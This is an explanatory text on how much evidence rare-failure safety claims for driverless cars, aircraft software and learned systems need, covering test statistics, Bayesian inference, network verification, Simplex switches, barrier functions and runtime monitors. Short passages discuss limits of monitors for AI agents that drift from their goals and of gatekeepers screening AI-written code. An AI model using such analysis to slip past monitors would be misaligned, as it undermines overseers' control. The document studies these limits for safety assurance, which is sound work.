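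To see why this works, suppose a kind of event has probability p. The chance that it is absent from n encounters and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next encounter is new. *Forking* (2026) sets out the identity behind the estimate:

E[K]/(n + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

where K is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in n + 1 encounters. Intuitively, any of the n + 1 encounters could have come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of encounters that are the only one of their kind. With 10,000 encounters, using n instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference.

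The identity assumes that encounters are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but neither is quite true on the road. One street festival can produce a dozen odd encounters in an hour, and a log from summer is a poor guide to the first snow. The result also depends on how engineers define a kind of encounter. A kangaroo may count as new if they log each species, but not if they log every animal as "animal on road". Some strange events may also go unrecorded because the detector overlooks them.

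A single example of a situation may not be enough, either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate beyond situations with no examples to include those with too few to support reliable performance.

Even a perfect estimate of how often new events occur would not measure how much harm they cause. The next one might be harmless, such as a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement, or dangerous, such as a lorry lying across the road. At a novelty rate of 0.5 per cent, new events would cause one crash in 20,000 encounters if one in 100 of them led to a crash, but one crash in two million encounters if only one in 10,000 did. The log of events seen only once would look the same in both cases. The estimate is most useful as a warning, because a fleet that still meets new kinds of event every day has not seen enough of its operating domain.

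### Comparing simulation with track and road

Most of the searches and failure rates described above come from simulators, and some simulators give different results when a test is rerun. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that some studies report simulated failure rates without evidence that they reflect real outcomes. It cites an analysis showing that the scoring method on CARLA's public leaderboard counts many failures that were not the test car's fault and misses some accidents that could happen on real roads.

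To check a simulator, engineers can stage the same concrete scenario on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. They should compare when the car detects the dummy and when it brakes, as well as where it stops. A simulator with unrealistically clear images and unrealistically weak brakes could predict the right stopping point on a dry track because the two errors cancel out, but be badly wrong in fog.

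Suppose the simulated car stops 0.8 metres further from the dummy than the real car does in all 20 staged scenarios. Engineers can then subtract 0.8 metres from other simulated gaps under similar conditions. A simulated gap of 2 metres still passes, but one of 0.5 metres probably means a collision. If the difference varies unpredictably and is sometimes as large as 3 metres, no single correction works, and a simulated gap of less than 3 metres is not good evidence that the real car would stop in time.

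A mismatch between simulation and reality undermines passes more than failures, because engineers can recreate a simulated crash to find out whether it is real, but nobody can recreate millions of simulated passes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reconstructs failed scenes with real objects to check whether models that describe a car's interior give consistent descriptions. A failure rate from importance sampling depends on all the verdicts, so errors in the simulator directly affect it.

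Which mismatch between simulation and real driving matters depends on the cause of the failure. Seyam and colleagues found that 95.9 per cent of DiffusionDrive's collisions on their benchmark were planning failures in which detection had worked reliably. Unnatural images are therefore unlikely to explain most of those collisions, but unnatural movements by other road users still could. *CriticalScenes* (2026) warns that synthetic environments can differ from real driving data in both respects.

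Road data allows a broader comparison between simulation and traffic, for example of how often the car brakes hard per 1,000 kilometres. But crashes are rare, so the comparison is weakest for the events that matter most. The lack of crash data is a particular problem for learned world models. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), models trained on real drives learn what follows a dangerous moment only from encounters that ended without a crash. Such a model could reproduce ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still show a pedestrian stepping clear of a car that would have hit them. The researchers staged pedestrian crossings to collect real sensor data from dangerous situations, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.

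## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

A failure rate calculated from simulation depends on a simulator and a model of traffic, and both may be wrong. Testing on real roads avoids both problems, but serious failures are so rare that even an unsafe fleet can drive a very long way without one. American drivers cause about 0.01 deaths per million miles, so a million miles without a death is very little evidence that a driverless fleet is safe.

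### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails in 1 per cent of trials, for example, would pass 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent.

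To find the limit for any number of trials, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. This gives

p ≈ 3/n

The limit is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after the test, and the actual rate could be much lower. If a robot arm puts 50 mugs on a shelf without breaking any, it may still break as many as 6 in 100, so small robot trials can support only modest claims.

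*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, a company's driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

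This is the best case. If one person dies during the test, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate precisely, or showing that it is lower than the human rate, takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock give these distances in miles:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
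|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20 per cent better and a test that has an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches human drivers at the start of a long test may be worse than them by the end. The average includes motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark, and a company would have to test its cars over more miles to show that they met it.

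### One failure per billion hours

Aviation has a stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems in civil airliners. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini think is unreasonable when engineers put numbers on all the other risks.

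Demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours by the 3/n bound, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

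They also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to run the tests faster than real time. This could work for a system that receives one input a month, but a flight controller receives ten or more a second and typically already uses most of its computer's capacity. Testers also need time to decide whether each output is correct.

The other shortcut is a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future failure rate from how the rate has fallen as programmers fixed faults. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

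Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who knows nothing about a program, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours. Better statistics would not help, because there is too little evidence. Engineers could build a system this reliable and not know it until it had been in service for a very long time.

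Testing can support less extreme claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Designers can also require less of a learned component by adding other safeguards. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment allows the warning to be lost once in 1,000 flight hours. About 3,000 hours without a failure would support the claim that the system meets this limit.

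### Rerunning the same scene

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one scene are not independent. In an invented example, engineers run 100 simulated scenes 50 times each and see no failures. If they count 5,000 trials, the upper limit is 0.06 per cent. But a car that stops for the pedestrian in the first run of a scene will probably stop in the other 49 too. The effective number of independent trials is roughly

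n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per scene. The correlation ρ measures how closely the outcomes of two runs of the same scene agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ρ = 0.8, the 5,000 runs are worth 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 124. The upper limit is then 3/124, or 2.4 per cent, which is 40 times as high.

Further reruns would barely help. With 100 scenes and this correlation, the effective number of independent trials cannot exceed 100/0.8, or 125, however many times each scene is run. Running 5,000 unrelated scenes once each would provide 5,000 independent trials for the same computing time.

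The formula is only approximate here, because it was designed to estimate the precision of an average rather than an upper limit. Engineers also can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since every outcome is the same, so they need earlier tests in which some runs failed. In the Apollo simulations, 72 per cent of collisions recurred in all nine reruns, which suggests that the correlation can be high.

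For a frozen network that receives the same input each time, ρ is 1. Pai defines the failure probability of such a model as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. A second run on the same image provides no information about any other image. Consecutive video frames have a similar problem, because 30 frames of one pedestrian do not test a detector on 30 pedestrians.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

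Before a company tests a car on the road, it has already tested the car's parts and driven it in simulation. The 3/n bound ignores this evidence. Bayesian inference includes it through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the road test begins. The test results then update these probabilities. But a full prior requires much more detail than anybody has evidence for, and when failures are rare, the answer can depend heavily on the unsupported details.

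*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. The assessor needs to state only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the death rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one least favourable to the company's claim.

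If nobody has died, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities. Either the car's death rate is exactly ε, with probability θ, or it is just above p, the limit that the company wants to prove. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be the human death rate, ε a rate 100 times lower, and θ = 0.9. Before the road test, the odds that the car meets the limit are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Miles without a death raise the odds, because a car that doesn't meet the limit is less likely to drive that far without one. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With θ = 0.1, the company would need 476 million miles.

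Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who was 95 per cent confident at the start would need no road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, but it also has to detect the danger. If it relies on the same detector that missed the pedestrian, it gives little reason for confidence. No amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor never stated a belief about lower rates.

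The method also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that no car's death rate can fall below some minimum. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can always fail. The minimum becomes important once somebody dies, because under the least favourable prior a good car then almost never kills anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. In the example with 90 per cent initial confidence, one death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, according to their theorem.

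In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one of the paper's authors says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that people still claim great safety on the basis of "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

### When earlier miles count for less

These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A software update breaks this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that only a long period without failures can show that a repair did no harm. On the strictest view, every update sets the count of miles back to zero.

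Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles when the company installs new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's 90 per cent confidence in the old version extends to the new one only through a comparison the assessor doubts.

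Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would take about ten months to drive 19 million miles. A company with a fleet that size that updated its software every month would replace each version long before the cars had driven that far with it.

The same figures apply if the software stays the same but the car moves to a new city, except that the assessor's confidence is now about the roads. A scan reader that moves to a new hospital may meet different scanners and different patients. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments.

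A company can also do most of its testing where driving is easy. In a hypothetical example, a car causes 1 death per billion miles on motorways and 30 per billion in cities. If the company does 90 per cent of its test miles on motorways, the expected rate in testing is 3.9 deaths per billion miles, well below the human average of 10.9. For customers who drive half their miles in cities, the expected rate would be 15.5.

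Even a representative mixture can hide a dangerous subgroup. Herd and colleagues tested a detector on 24,650 pedestrians in images from a driving dataset. It found 65 per cent of them overall, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. These are misses in single images, not crashes, and 22 pedestrians are too few for a firm estimate, especially if several appeared in the same image. Still, the overall figure looked very precise and did not show the problem.

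The remedy is to limit the failure rate for each subgroup, but this multiplies the testing. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of 20 combinations of weather and light takes 300 independent trials per combination, or 6,000 in total. The trials in fog may take the longest to collect.

### Can minor events stand in for severe ones?

The main objection to these numbers is that engineers can count more frequent events instead of waiting for deaths. Americans report about 174 crashes for every road death, so engineers can show that a fleet matches the human crash rate if it drives 1.6 million miles without a crash, which 100 cars could do in a month. Hard braking and near misses are even more common. If these events rise and fall with deaths, engineers can infer the death rate from them.

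However, the ratio of crashes to deaths for human drivers may not apply to a machine. Suppose a driverless car never gets distracted and so avoids 80 per cent of ordinary crashes, but sometimes fails to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway. It might have 38 crashes and 2 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 190 and 1.09 for human drivers. An assessor who looked only at crashes would think it five times safer, even though it kills nearly twice as many people. Similarly, finding more tumours through medical imaging does not necessarily prevent more deaths, which is one reason for screening trials that follow patients over time.

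One of the weaker substitutes is counting disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating a falling trend in disengagements useful for planning, but not suitable for claims about safety. The number may fall because the car has improved, or because the company has chosen easier routes or told its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

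Engineers can test the link between minor and severe events in stages, first for injuries and much later for deaths. Human drivers have about 40 reported injuries for every 100 reported crashes. If a driverless fleet had 80 injuries in its first 100 crashes, its crashes would clearly be more harmful than those of human drivers, and its crash rate alone would overstate its safety. At the human crash rate, a fleet would have 100 crashes in about 53 million miles. Checking the link to deaths takes far longer, because even 1,000 crashes would lead to only about six deaths at the human ratio. A fleet would need more than 500 million miles to have that many crashes, nearly twice the distance that using minor events as a substitute for severe ones was meant to avoid.

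Until then, engineers can examine the causes of individual events. If a car bumps a pedestrian at walking pace because it detected them late, the same delay could kill at 50 km/h, so fewer such bumps would be a good sign. If most of the car's crashes happen when other drivers hit it from behind at traffic lights, a fall in crashes is almost no evidence of how it responds to a pedestrian behind a van. In either case, if near misses rise suddenly after an update, the company can withdraw the update within days instead of waiting for a death.

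## What can be proved beforehand or enforced during operation?

Even a long run of tests without a failure shows only that failures are probably rare. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that no tester would have tried. Engineers can also run an unproved system with a simpler one that intervenes before the unproved system does something dangerous. Both approaches support stronger claims than testing can, but only under assumptions that somebody has to check.

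### Carrying a range through a network

Neural-network verification calculates what a trained network can output for every input in a stated range. Take an invented network that decides how hard a car should brake for an obstacle. Its input x is the distance to the obstacle in tens of metres, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 3 − x)

The output, y = h₁ + 2h₂, is the braking in m/s². Engineers want to prove that the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more whenever the obstacle is 10 to 20 metres away (x between 1 and 2).

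Over that range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 1 and 2, so the output must lie between 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The lower limit is below 2.5, so the proof fails even though the network meets the requirement. The limit is too low because the calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs at 10 metres, with the smallest h₂, which occurs at 20 metres, and one obstacle cannot be at both distances.

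Splitting the range in half solves the problem. The same calculation then gives outputs of 3 to 4.5 for distances of 10 to 15 metres and 2.5 to 4 for 15 to 20 metres, so both halves meet the requirement. A more precise method tracks how each neuron depends on x. Neither neuron's formula goes below zero over the full range, so y = (x − 1) + 2(3 − x) = 5 − x, and the output's exact limits are 3 and 4.

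In a larger network, many neurons are zero for some inputs in the range and positive for others, and the program may have to examine the two cases separately. Fifty such neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. The best tools calculate linear bounds like 5 − x and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed on the same tasks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or fail to settle the task. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

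The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. They included small controllers, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and many image classifiers. The largest network was used in only 18 tasks, and in some of those only one pixel could vary. The difficulty of verification depends on a network's type as well as its size. Two vision transformers, a design common in modern image software, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because the team that supplied them had cut down the layers to make verification feasible. These two networks labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

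The people who proposed the tasks also chose their difficulty, so the winner's 94 per cent does not measure the share of useful properties that engineers can prove. For the transformers, they left out images on which a violation or a proof was easy to find.

Developers can train networks so that their behaviour is easier to prove, but this lowers accuracy. One image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would withstand pixel changes up to a set size for 66.0 per cent. When the developers trained the same design to withstand pixel changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

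An assessor also has to trust the tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and an early prototype gave 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts may miss false proofs, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance and a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid violation. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

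Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, so rounding could invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.0000001. It hardly matters for the braking network, whose true minimum is 0.5 m/s² above the requirement.

### A stable label can be wrong

Many of the competition's tasks concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the label the network gives it. For an image x and a limit ε, the tool must show that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each pixel may become at most one step brighter or darker on a scale of 256 levels.

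This definition does not include the true label. If a network labels a picture of the half-hidden child "no pedestrian", a tool may prove that every picture within one brightness step also gets "no pedestrian". The proof would be correct, but the car would still not brake. Engineers can limit the proofs to pictures that the network labels correctly, but they then need a person to say what each picture shows.

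Such a proof also covers very few of the images a camera might record. If the child takes one step, many pixels change by far more than one brightness level, and the new image needs its own proof. Engineers would prefer to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

One way around this is to put a second network, which generates images, in front of the first. In one set of competition tasks, the first network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and draws the view for the steering network to process. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so engineers can prove statements about the aircraft's position and heading. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator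 can draw, so it does not cover glare from a wet surface if the generator never draws it.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Because of this, some people doubt that AI can be verified at all. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies Turing's result to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must admit only those that never open a certain safe.

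One such program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century but not proved. For any program P, the program "run P, then open the safe" is safe exactly when P never stops. A gatekeeper that judged every program correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but no method can prove every safe program safe.

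The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops clearly will not open the safe. A gatekeeper can refuse whatever it cannot prove safe, which blocks some safe programs but lets no unsafe ones through. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones.

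Most of the networks in this field avoid the problem of undecidability. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a feed-forward network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. Engineers could in principle check such a network by trying every input, but the number of possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the computing time rules this out. Some proofs become practical when engineers calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

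A car or robot runs its network in a loop, and Melo and colleagues warn that this can reintroduce the halting problem. They suggest limiting the number of steps. That makes every question answerable in theory, but Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for almost as long as the limit allows.

Induction often works better. If a car starts in a safe state, and every command it may give leads from one safe state to another, it stays safe however long it runs. One set of competition tasks requires proofs of this kind for control problems with two to six variables, such as position and speed. A street has far more variables, and nobody knows the exact rules by which they change.

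### Simplex

Proofs made beforehand depend on complete models and fixed assumptions, as Ferrando notes, so engineers also check systems while they run. For a network that always finishes its calculation, Melo and colleagues propose checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with one known to be acceptable. A car needs a more elaborate method, because full braking is an acceptable replacement 30 metres from a pedestrian but useless at 5 metres.

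The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A switch must transfer control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned planner drives a car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 m/s², and the switch decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hand over to it. Before each decision, the switch calculates what would happen if the planner kept control until the next one and accelerated at 3 m/s², the worst it could do. The car would cover 1.4 metres and reach 14.3 m/s, and would then need another 17 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand over to the simple controller while the obstacle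 is still about 18.5 metres away.

Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switch and this calculation, but they need no proof about the planner. The drawback is that the switch sometimes overrides better driving by the planner. For example, a car that could have slowed down and steered around the pedestrian behind the van will brake in a straight line instead, because the simple controller has no other response. The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the planner, such as requiring a few metres of extra space, or the car could alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

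### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects commands gradually instead of handing over all at once. It is a formula whose value is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

In a hypothetical example, the distance d is 30 m, the speed v is 14 m/s and the available braking b is 6 m/s². The stopping distance is 196/12, or about 16.3 m, so h is about 13.7 m.

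A safety filter then limits how fast this margin may shrink. It usually requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is a number that engineers choose. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never becomes negative. If the car accelerates at a (negative when it brakes), the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b). With full braking, a = −b and the margin stays constant.

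Suppose α is 1 per second and the planner commands constant speed. The margin would shrink at 14 metres per second, slightly faster than the permitted 13.7, so the filter changes the command to braking at 0.14 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. At the same speed but only 20 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 3.7 metres and the filter requires braking at 4.4 m/s², rising to the full 6 m/s² when the margin is zero.

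All of this depends on the numbers in the formula. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24.5 metres to stop, and the margin at 30 metres is 5.5 metres instead of 13.7. A delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond adds another 4.2 metres to the stopping distance. If the detector reports an obstacle at 30 metres that is really at 15, the car can no longer stop in time, although the filter still calculates a comfortable margin.

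### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Such perception errors are more likely when a network receives input unlike its training data, so engineers add monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor for cameras. It measures the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each training image, and records the range that contains nearly all the values for each property. During operation, it rejects any image with a value outside one of these ranges. More elaborate monitors use another neural network to recognise unfamiliar content, such as a kind of vehicle missing from the training data.

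However, unfamiliarity is not the same as danger. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on off-road robots, points out that unfamiliar ground may be safe and that familiar ground may become unsafe as the robot interacts with it. Similarly, a detector can correctly detect the first purple car it encounters but miss a pedestrian in an ordinary coat.

Other monitors therefore look for signs that the network itself is failing. One type records the network's internal values when it makes a correct detection during training, then raises an alarm if later values fall outside the recorded ranges. This type can miss failures too. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a detector can overlook a person while its internal signals look normal, so the paper adds information from a separate, more general model.

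### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each output and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose a detector estimates the distance to pedestrians, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance 90 per cent of the time. They collect 99 new cases with known distances, called calibration cases, and record the size of each error. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, every later estimate gets a range of plus or minus 1.8 metres.

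Engineers choose the 90th because the next case brings the total to 100. If that case comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of ranking 90th or better. In general, with n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, engineers take the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method requires no assumptions about how the network works, which makes it attractive for networks that nobody can analyse.

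The safety filter can assume the shortest distance in the range. With an estimate of 30 metres, it would use 28.2, and the margin would fall from 13.7 to 11.9 metres. In medicine, a system that reads scans can pass a scan to a radiologist when its plausible answers include both "tumour" and "no tumour".

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If one encounter in ten happens in fog, the range could contain the true distance 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and only 45 per cent in fog, and the average would still be 90 per cent. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases in a set, the figure for a particular set will typically differ from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points.

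Even the average fails when conditions change. If the same car moves to a city where four encounters in ten happen in fog, the range will be right only 75 per cent of the time. Recalibrating with local cases would restore the average, but engineers must first notice the change. Consecutive video frames also break the assumption behind the ranking, because they are not independent cases.

### A monitor experiment

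Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved range for landing. The second used brightness and similar properties to detect unfamiliar images, and the third checked values inside the network. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the network's training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, by a strict standard that also counted boxes drawn too loosely around the runway as errors.

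The first three columns give shares of all images. The last follows from them by arithmetic.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approved range only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
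| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent if the same number had been discarded at random. The monitor of internal values did nearly as well alone while rejecting far fewer correct outputs. Some rejections of correct outputs are not really false alarms, because an aircraft outside its approved range should arguably not use the network even when the network happens to be right.

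The monitor for unfamiliar images did better on images that the researchers had damaged. With the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and this monitor rejected every image. The monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of images and missed them on 76.9 per cent. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good outputs are not yet ready for safety-critical use.

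Driving monitors can have the same problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning agrees with its planned path. Versions that described the path only relative to the car flagged 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe plans, but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. They cannot detect a dangerous plan that agrees with equally mistaken reasoning.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) report better results for a monitor that predicts collisions of the Apollo driving system in simulation. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more dangerous moments than the monitors they compared it with, and its median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 2.3 seconds, so a typical warning would be early enough, though some would come later. The false-alarm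 rate is harder to accept, because a car that checked ten moments a second would average one false alarm every two seconds. A practical design might wait for several alarms in a row, but this would use up some of the warning time.

### Monitors that share the system's errors

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they may rely on the same faulty perception as the system they protect. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car with an emergency brake that engages whenever the object detector finds an obstacle too close. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner keeps the car moving and the brake doesn't engage.

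*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows how much safety can depend on perception. It reports on 54 simulated driving scenarios run with three controllers. When the simulator supplied the true positions, all 54 ended safely. When a learned perception system supplied them, 45 ended with the car hitting the vehicle in front or leaving its lane. The controllers were not at fault, and a proof that they were safe, assuming accurate positions, would have remained valid in all 45 failures.

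The researchers then added a correction to the system. For each perception output, the correction uses earlier data to compute a set of states the car might be in, then chooses commands that account for that uncertainty. This prevented 33 of the 45 failures. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the set at some point, so the mathematical guarantee did not apply.

Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor* for AI agents that may drift from their goals. If two situations leave identical internal records but only one is acceptable, no monitor that reads just the record can judge both correctly. The same reasoning applies to a car. An empty street and an otherwise empty street where the detector has missed a child produce the same list of objects, so any monitor that works from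 the list must give the same result for both.

The information must come from another source, such as radar or a second camera in a different position. As with two scan readers, the second source helps only where it makes different mistakes from the first. A parked van, for example, can hide a child from both sensors. If a radar misses half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, adding it only halves the risk of missing a pedestrian.

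Conventional safety monitors often use a second source of this kind. For vision, however, Dario and colleagues note that there is usually no straightforward alternative to another neural network, which may have learned from similar pictures. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor that compares different perception models and another that checks for unfamiliar scenes. The developers report that both worked in a first evaluation, but they tested each separately and have not yet measured error rates.

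Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate how far to trust the detector from conditions such as light, rain and fog. A light sensor can detect darkness even when the camera has missed a pedestrian, so the car can slow down before anything goes wrong. The method cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian in good light.

### When there is no safe state to fall back on

Even with a perfect monitor, the system needs a safe action to switch to. A car on a quiet street can stop, and so can a robot arm carrying a mug. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind at high speed. It must change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, using the perception that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. A surgical robot may be able to freeze safely for a minute while holding a blood vessel closed, but freezing halfway through a stitch may leave the patient bleeding.

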